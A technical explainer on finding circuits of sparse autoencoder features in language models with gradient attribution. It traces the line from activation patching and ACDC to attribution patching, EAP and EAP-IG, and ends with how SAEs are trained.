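# Finding circuits of sparse autoencoder features with gradient attribution

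## Features, circuits and interventions

A sparse feature circuit is a graph of a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of one of the network's behaviours. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the network's activations that an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned to pick out. Its edges are the influences of one feature on another. Researchers can find the graph with gradient attribution, which uses derivatives of the network's output to estimate how much each feature matters, for many features at once. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the network for each feature. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used gradient attribution to find circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and worked out, among other things, how the model picks a verb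 that agrees with its subject.

This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithm that a trained network runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that effort into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. Most of the difficulty with circuits comes from choosing the parts, and that choice depends on how the network is built.

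### The transformer as a running sum

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The models in question are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, and each part adds its output to the vector already there:

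$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

The running total $h$ at each token position is called the residual stream. This way of describing transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory. A late layer receives the sum of the embedding and every earlier output, so what layer 2 adds can affect layer 20 without passing through the layers in between.

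Only attention moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. For example, the word after "The athlete that the managers like" should be a singular verb. The model predicts that verb at the last position, but the singular noun is at the second, so attention has to carry over the information that the subject is singular.

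An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The neurons are the numbers that the nonlinear function outputs.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which the softmax function converts to probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and this matrix is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for every attention head, every MLP layer and the original embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this decomposition in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The decomposition makes it reasonable to ask how much one component contributed to a prediction. However, a component's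 own term in the sum misses much of its effect, because its output also changes what all the later layers compute, and those layers are nonlinear.

### Neurons, superposition and features

Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers, the parts given by a model's architecture, are poor units to study. Layers are too coarse, and heads and neurons are usually polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. A reader would learn very little from a circuit diagram containing that neuron.

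Polysemantic neurons have two possible explanations, and both may hold in the same network. One is that the network's features are perfectly separate but do not line up with its neurons. Suppose two features lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, although a rotation would separate them without losing any information. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic neurons do not prove that features are crowded together.

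The other account is crowding, or superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. If a network uses such directions, each active feature looks a little like several others. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the idea as an ordering of sizes, with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

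Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, independently, and the network stores both in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, a negative $h$ means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $p = 0.01$, it fails on one input in ten thousand, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would be wrong on one in a hundred. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout of $h$ recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

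Networks can learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks, and Sharkey and colleagues (2025) still listed as an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

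Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property of the input that a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively favoured the last. Work on feature circuits avoids the problem by defining a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space that an SAE has learned, with a coefficient that is zero on most inputs.

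An SAE is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of coefficients, and its decoder multiplies each learned direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation and pushes most coefficients to zero. The encoder ends in a nonlinear cut-off, so it can suppress small amounts of interference, as the example with two features requires. The sum never matches the activation exactly. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the error made up between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance of the activation, and they kept it in the analysis as a separate node.

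An SAE feature can be readable without the network using it. Shi and colleagues separate claims about a feature into six levels. A claim near the bottom is that some property can be decoded from the activations. The top level is an account that correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. Labeling a feature "plural nouns" after looking at the texts that activate it supports a claim low on that scale. A circuit is a claim near the top and needs a different kind of evidence.

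### Circuits

Any calculation can be drawn as a computation graph, with a node for each quantity and an edge from each quantity to every other quantity calculated directly from it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the whole network as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ the set of edges. The graph has no loops because the calculation runs in one direction only. A circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out one coherent piece of computation.

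In the graphs of Marks and colleagues, a node is the coefficient of one SAE feature, or one SAE error, at one token position, so the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. This matters for a behaviour like verb agreement, where a feature for plural nouns plays a different role on the subject than on another noun closer to the verb.

Any set of nodes and edges is a subgraph, whether or not it explains anything. Calling a subgraph a circuit for verb agreement means claiming that it accounts for how the model does verb agreement, and that claim may be wrong.

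### Metrics, paired prompts and the indirect effect

Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns and inactive on singular ones. This correlation doesn't show that the feature affects the network's choice of verb. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature's value while the network is running and check whether the choice of verb changes.

For this the behaviour has to become a single number, the metric $m$. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of prompts, "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the metric

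$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

The metric is negative when "is" is the more likely continuation and positive when "are" is. A value of −2 means that "is" is about seven times as likely as "are". Both probabilities come from the same softmax, so the metric equals the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

The clean input, "The teacher", is the prompt whose processing we want to explain. The patch input, "The teachers", supplies replacement values. The two prompts differ only in grammatical number, so any difference inside the network between the two runs must come from that change.

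The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in the metric when the node takes its value from the patch input while the rest of the prompt stays clean:

$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" notation comes from the study of causation and marks a value that the experimenter has forced rather than one that occurred on its own. In practice, one runs the model on "The teachers" and stores the value of $a$. Then one runs it on "The teacher", overwrites $a$ with the stored value, lets the network compute everything after that point as usual, and subtracts the clean metric from the new one.

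In an invented example, the metric is −2 on "The teacher" and +2 on "The teachers". Replacing one node in the clean run moves the metric from −2 to +1, so the indirect effect is 3, out of a total difference of 4. The model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after a singular noun. An effect this large means that, on this pair of prompts, the node carries information about whether the noun is singular or plural, and that later parts of the network use this information to predict the verb. A negative effect would mean that the node's value from the plural prompt makes "is" more likely.

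A small effect is harder to interpret. If a node has the same value on both prompts, replacing one value with the other changes nothing, so the node's indirect effect is zero. A feature that is active wherever a verb is due could be indispensable to predicting both "is" and "are", yet comparing these two prompts would not show it. The choice of patch input therefore determines which parts of the computation can be detected. Ferrando and colleagues point to another complication, self-repair, in which later components compensate for the change and hide the node's importance.

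Some behaviours, such as predicting the next word in an ordinary passage, have no natural contrasting prompt. For these, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead, and the effect is $m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$.

### Forward passes, backward passes and gradients

Activation patching measures indirect effects exactly, but it takes a separate forward pass (one run of the network from tokens to logits) for every node. Marks and colleagues attached SAEs to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, and each feature counts as a separate node at every token position. Running the network once per node is infeasible for graphs of that size.

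The gradient of the metric at a node is the rate at which the metric changes for small changes in the node's value. If the gradient at a feature is 0.5, raising its coefficient by 0.1 raises the metric by about 0.05. The gradient accounts for every path from the node to the output, including those through later layers.

A backward pass computes these gradients by applying the chain rule from the metric back towards the input, using the activations stored during the forward pass. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every node and takes compute of the same order as a forward pass. Training uses the same procedure but then adjusts the weights, which stay fixed here. Attribution patching estimates a node's indirect effect by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its patch and clean values. The estimate is accurate to the extent that the metric changes linearly between those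 values.

The whole task then runs as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, a metric that captures it, and a set of prompts, in clean and patch pairs where possible.
2. Attach SAEs to the model's layers, so that features and errors become nodes of the computation graph.
3. Score the nodes by estimating the indirect effect of each on the metric.
4. Score the edges by estimating how much of that effect passes directly from one node to another.
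5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges whose scores exceed a threshold. Marks and colleagues discard the weak nodes before they turn to the edges.
6. Test what is left, for instance by switching off everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives (its faithfulness).

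## Earlier circuit discovery, from patching every component to one backward pass

Most of this procedure is older than the use of sparse autoencoders on language models. Researchers developed it between 2020 and early 2024 on graphs whose nodes were mostly whole attention heads and MLP layers. Later researchers, some of whom had helped develop the method, applied it to graphs whose nodes were features. Yonatan Belinkov and Can Rager both co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Belinkov had also co-written the 2020 study that applied the indirect effect to language models, and Rager had co-written the paper that introduced edge attribution patching.

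### Measuring the effect of one component

The indirect effect comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for studying treatments that work by more than one route. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied this method to gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. The treatment was a change to the prompt, and the indirect effect was the part that passed through a given neuron or attention head.

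After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by patching its value for "man" into the run on "nurse". To measure the direct effect, they ran the model on "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run a model on both prompts and mix neuron values from the two runs in any combination, whereas nobody in a drug trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

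To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and replaced the attention weights of one or more heads. In GPT-2 small, replacing the weights of ten heads had as much effect as replacing those of all 144, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. This was encouraging for circuit discovery, because a circuit for an effect spread evenly over all the heads would have been no simpler than the model.

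Researchers now usually call this experiment activation patching, and some call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to do it. Patching one head at a time also identifies only the important heads, without showing which heads pass information to which others.

### A circuit traced by hand

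In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out those connections for one behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

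Wang and colleagues mainly used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with three unrelated names. They started at the logits and looked for heads that affect them directly rather than through other heads. Three heads in the late layers strongly raised the logit difference. These heads attend to the indirect object and copy it to the output, so the researchers named them name mover heads. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the vectors for many names by each head's output matrices. In over 95 per cent of cases, the name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

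Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and then copies information from the value vectors at those positions. They patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Working further back in the same way, they found heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

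Two of the classes caused trouble for later methods. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the correct answer, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads do little until someone disables the ordinary name movers, then take over the copying. This is a case of self-repair, and patching one head at a time can miss the backups completely.

The explanation also has gaps, which Wang and colleagues acknowledged. It covers only attention. The model still did the task well when they disabled any one MLP layer after the first, but failed when they disabled all of those layers. The circuit also failed the hardest of their tests. Even so, the task became a standard benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies it again using sparse features in the same model.

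### Automating the search

Path patching back from the logits is repetitive. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm to automate it, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). A researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the kind of node. ACDC then removes edges from the graph until only the ones it classifies as important are left.

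To judge an edge, ACDC compares two probability distributions over the next token: $P$ from the full model and $Q$ from the model with some edges removed. It compares them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the patch inputs and store all the activations. Start with the full graph.
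2. Put the nodes in reverse order, from the output back to the input.
3. At the current node, take one incoming edge and remove it. The node now receives the sender's value from the patch input along that edge, while the sender's other edges stay as they were.
4. Run the model on the clean inputs and compute the KL divergence from the full model.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
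6. Go on to the next incoming edge, and after the last one to the next node.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Removed edges stay removed during later tests, so the result can depend on the order of the tests, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one case. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour. ACDC discards whichever it tests first, because removing that edge changes nothing, and then keeps the other because it is now necessary. The resulting circuit works but contains only half of the mechanism. Patching each edge separately in the intact model would miss both, because patching either one alone changes nothing.

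ACDC did well on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it recovered only heads from the hand-found circuit, but it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small.

The results depended heavily on the choice of metric. A logit difference can rise above the full model's value as well as fall below it, and in one early run that maximised the logit difference, it moved between 1.5 and 5.0 as the graph shrank. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence because it avoids this ambiguity and doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers.

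They compared methods by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method separates the edges of the circuit found by hand from all the others. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One of the methods was a gradient score that Michel, Levy and Neubig devised in 2019 to decide which heads to delete from a network. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to patch inputs. Because it scored components rather than edges, they counted an edge as kept when the components at both ends were kept.

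| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric | Gradient score with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.821 |

In the docstring task, a small attention-only transformer predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC with KL divergence has the highest area on all three tasks, but with each task's own metric, the gradient score beats ACDC on two of them without any search. Conmy and colleagues note in an appendix that their version of the score is the same as attribution patching, apart from an absolute value.

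### One backward pass for every node

*Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up of a project he worked on at Anthropic, describes the technique and gives much of the credit to his colleagues there. The motive was to save compute. Activation patching is practical for a small model or for coarse patches, but Nanda writes that it takes too much compute for single neurons or for the connection between every pair of heads.

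The estimate follows from a Taylor expansion. Take one node, and let $f(a)$ be the metric on the clean input when the node's activation is forced to $a$ and everything after it is recomputed. At the node's own clean value nothing has changed, so $f(a_{\text{clean}}) = m(x_{\text{clean}})$. The indirect effect is $f(a_{\text{patch}}) - f(a_{\text{clean}})$. Expanding $f$ around the clean value gives

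$$f(a_{\text{patch}}) = f(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \nabla f(a_{\text{clean}}) + \text{terms of second order and higher}$$

Dropping the higher terms and subtracting $f(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves

$$\text{IE} \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \nabla_a m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For an attention head, $a$ is a vector, and the formula multiplies each entry of $a$ by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the products. An SAE feature at one position has a single coefficient, so computing its score takes one multiplication.

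One forward pass on the patch input gives $a_{\text{patch}}$ for every node, one on the clean input gives every $a_{\text{clean}}$, and one backward pass from the clean metric gives all the gradients. These gradients do not depend on which node is patched or what value replaces it, so each node then requires only a subtraction and a product. Exact patching requires a new forward pass for each node, because replacing a different node changes everything downstream.

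Dropping those terms introduces error, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways the estimate fails.

### Scoring edges instead of nodes

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges. Take an edge from an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$. Patching the edge means that $v$ receives the patch value of $u$, while every other component still receives the clean value. The input to $v$ is the sum of all the earlier outputs. A small change in what $u$ sends to $v$ therefore changes the input of $v$ by exactly the same amount, and the gradient with respect to the edge equals the gradient with respect to the input of $v$:

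$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{patch}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \, \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

All the edges into $v$ share one gradient, so the same three passes are enough to score every edge in the graph. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages these scores over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by absolute value, and keeps the top $k$. Because the ranking ignores sign, the circuit can also include edges that work against the correct answer.

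Syed and colleagues tested EAP against ACDC on the indirect-object, Greater-Than and docstring tasks, again using the circuits found by hand as the reference. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the docstring task, they also ran ACDC on the graph EAP had pruned, and the combination did better than EAP alone.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the number of forward passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. That would be true if ACDC tested every possible subgraph. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for this model, with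 separate edges for each head's queries, keys and values. Testing tens of thousands of edges still takes far more computation than three passes.

Although EAP did well, Syed and colleagues found that its estimates agreed only weakly with the exact effects on the docstring task, where the model was small enough for them to patch every edge. The estimates explained 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. The researchers concluded that attribution patching makes an edge look about twice as important as it is.

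The slope near one half mostly reflects scatter, so halving every estimate would not correct the errors. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, so the two sets of scores must have had almost the same spread. Some edges had estimates that were far too high. The worst outliers that Syed and colleagues examined all started at the model's embeddings. When they moved the value on such an edge gradually from clean to patch, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean end overestimated the effect.

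Poor estimates can still rank edges correctly. Suppose three edges have true effects of 2, 1 and 0.1, and the estimates are 4, 1.2 and 0.3. The order is right, so keeping the top two edges gives the correct circuit. Large errors at the top of the list greatly lower $R^2$, because it depends on squared errors, but they don't change the circuit if those edges stay above the cut-off. Most edges have almost no effect, and their estimates only have to fall below the cut-off. The damaging error is an estimate close to zero for an important edge, which leaves that edge out of the circuit.

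The area under the ROC curve measures how well EAP recovers circuits that people found by hand, and both Conmy and colleagues and Syed and colleagues warned that those circuits are imperfect. A high score is evidence that EAP finds components a human would have picked, but it doesn't show that the resulting circuit can do the task. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit and found that its faithfulness was zero.

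### When the gradient is zero

EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that had worked best for ACDC. KL divergence compares the output distributions of the altered and unaltered models, but EAP takes its gradient on the clean input before altering anything, when the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum. The derivative of $D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ with respect to the logit of token $t$ is $Q(t) - P(t)$, which is zero for every token when $Q = P$. By the chain rule, the gradient is then zero at every node, so EAP gives every edge a score of exactly zero. ACDC avoids this problem because it removes the edge before measuring the divergence.

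Syed and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using metrics such as the logit difference, but those metrics can also have flat regions. If an activation has already pushed the metric into a flat region at the clean input, the metric's gradient with respect to that activation is close to zero there, even though replacing the activation with its patch value would change the metric a lot.

Hanna and colleagues dealt with both cases by borrowing integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had published in 2017 for finding which parts of an input matter to a prediction. It averages the gradient along a path between two inputs instead of taking it at one end. Text has no halfway point between "key" and "keys", but their embeddings do. Write $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{patch}}$ for the token embeddings of the two prompts. EAP-IG runs the model on $K$ blends of them and scores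 an edge by

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u^{\text{patch}} - a_u^{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, m\!\left(e_{\text{patch}} + \tfrac{k}{K}(e_{\text{clean}} - e_{\text{patch}})\right)$$

With $K = 1$ the only point is the clean input, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues used $K = 5$, so the model ran on inputs that were 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent clean. With KL divergence, the gradient is still zero at the fully clean input, but it is non-zero at the other four. The method takes about five times as long as EAP, and that time does not grow with the number of edges.

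Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuits for faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small, giving every edge outside the circuit its patch value. EAP's largest failures were on two tasks that the earlier comparison had not included. On subject–verb agreement, with prompts like "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. At 100 and 200 edges, the circuit was empty after they deleted the nodes that were cut off from the input or the output. EAP-IG scored that edge highly and avoided the problem. On the other task, naming the category of a thing, as in "diamonds, and other", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, when EAP's was about halfway to full faithfulness.

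Results were worse on the indirect-object task. With the logit difference as the metric, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Some of the loss in faithfulness therefore came from the approximation, and averaging the gradient did not recover it.

Hanna and colleagues' analysis of why EAP-IG usually beats EAP also supports the argument about rankings. The difference between the two methods' errors was much smaller than the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching (above 0.8 on every task), but over the whole list of edges its ranking was further from the exact one than EAP's. Its ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. That was enough to produce more faithful circuits, since the tens of thousands of edges further down the list hardly matter.

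The path doesn't need many points either. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and patch inputs did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues also tried the version of integrated gradients from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which blends node activations instead of embeddings. Its circuits were about as faithful, but it took longer because it has to process the layers one at a time.

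### From components to features

All of these circuits have heads and MLP layers as nodes, so they have the problem of polysemantic parts. An edge between two heads shows that information passes between them but not what the information is. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to work out what each class of heads does.

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, February 2024) traced circuits between features instead. The paper found these features with sparse autoencoders and called them dictionary features, after dictionary learning, the older name for learning such directions. It studied a 1.2-million-parameter transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and trained a dictionary on everything that writes to the residual stream, namely the embeddings and the output of every attention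 and MLP layer.

Their method uses no patch input. It starts from one active feature and divides up its activation among the earlier features that produced it. For attention this is almost exact. If the attention weights stay fixed and layer normalisation counts as linear, the output of an attention layer is a weighted sum of the earlier features. Suppose feature $k$ is active at position $j$ with coefficient $w_k$ and direction $d_k$, and a head at position $i$ attends to $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$. Its contribution through that head to a later feature with encoder direction $e$ is

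$$A_{ij}\, w_k \; e^\top W_O W_V\, d_k$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. MLP layers are not linear, so He and colleagues used an approximation. The common activation functions have the form $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, a value multiplied by a gate. They held the gate at its actual value on the input and treated the rest as linear. When the function is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, this gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the feature's contribution to the input, so the method is a close relative of attribution patching.

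One circuit showed how the model computes that a piece has been flipped. In Othello, a player flips the opponent's pieces by trapping them in a line between two of their own. The three largest contributions to the feature for one flipped piece came from earlier features, each representing one of three consecutive moves along a line. The MLP layer combined them roughly as a logical "and". This explanation is more specific than a graph of heads could provide, but it covers only one board position, and He and colleagues did not claim that the model always works this way.

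To check the approximation, He and colleagues took 180 strongly active MLP features and listed the five most important earlier features for each, once with their method and once by patching each earlier feature directly. The overlap between the lists, measured as shared features divided by all distinct features, averaged 0.68, about the value for two lists that share four of their five features. The method fails when either of two features would be enough to activate a third. It can then attribute the activation to a constant bias term and miss both features. It also takes the attention weights as given. They could break down a single attention score into pairs of features, but could not explain why one position received more attention than the others.

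Even this small model had about 1,000 active features in each residual stream, and He and colleagues left larger language models to future work. Their method explains why a feature is active but does not measure how much it matters to a chosen behaviour. A month later, Marks and colleagues scored SAE features in language models with the metrics, paired prompts and gradient estimates that researchers had developed for attention heads.

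## Attaching sparse autoencoders to a model's layers

Researchers train an SAE on activations copied from a finished model, so the model's output doesn't depend on the SAE. This means they can't patch an SAE feature or take a gradient at it, as they can with an attention head, which is part of the model. To score features the way others had scored heads, Marks and colleagues first had to insert the SAEs into the forward pass without changing what the model computes.

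### Encoder, decoder and training loss

Let $x$ be the activation at one layer and one token position, a vector of $n$ numbers. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, which introduces a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write an SAE with $M$ features as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

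where $M$ is much larger than $n$. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a bias. The result is the feature's pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most pre-activations to zero, and what remains are the coefficients $f_i$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $v_i$ of one feature.

Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as what the feature reads from the model and the decoder vector as what it writes back. The two can differ, so the texts that activate a feature can be a poor guide to its effect.

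The SAEs of Marks and colleagues also subtract the decoder's bias from $x$ before encoding, and they use a ReLU for $\sigma$. The encoder formula in their appendix leaves out the ReLU, so implementing it as written would give negative coefficients and hardly any exact zeros.

Training usually minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, $S$ penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The two aims conflict because an SAE can reconstruct $x$ more closely by using more features. Researchers want to limit L0, the number of non-zero coefficients, but L0 changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Early SAEs, including those of Marks and colleagues, instead used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients.

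The L1 penalty makes feature coefficients too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with a true coefficient of 3, and $\lambda = 1$. The SAE's loss is $(3 - f)^2 + f$, which is smallest at $f = 2.5$. With an L0 penalty the best value is still 3, because the penalty is the same for any non-zero coefficient. In a feature circuit, the missing 0.5 would be part of the error node, so some of the feature's effect would look like something the SAE had failed to capture.

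Training could also reduce the L1 penalty without making the coefficients sparser, by making every coefficient tiny and every decoder direction correspondingly long. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1 to prevent this.

### Which features are active

The function $\sigma$ decides which features are active. There are three common rules:

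- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, keeps the pre-activation if it is above the threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero.

Here is what they do with four features at two invented token positions:

| Rule | Pre-activations 5, 2, 0.4, −1 | Pre-activations 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
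| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.4, 0 | 3, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 |
| TopK, $K = 2$ | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 1 | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

When a feature is absent, interference from other features can still leave its pre-activation slightly above zero, so the feature is active after ReLU. Training could remove these false positives by lowering the encoder's bias, but that would also lower the coefficient when the feature is present. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that TopK and JumpReLU work better than ReLU because they separate detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its size.

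TopK needs no sparsity penalty because $K$ fixes the maximum number of active features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed it for language models for this reason in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Its drawback is that a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* describes a variant that lets this number vary between tokens by choosing the largest activations across a whole training batch. The variant later replaces that choice with one threshold for all features.

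JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary, but its thresholds are harder to train. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing on a given input, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is zero. But the loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient of this average loss from the pre-activations close to the threshold, which lets them penalise L0 directly. On Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features, and often slightly better.

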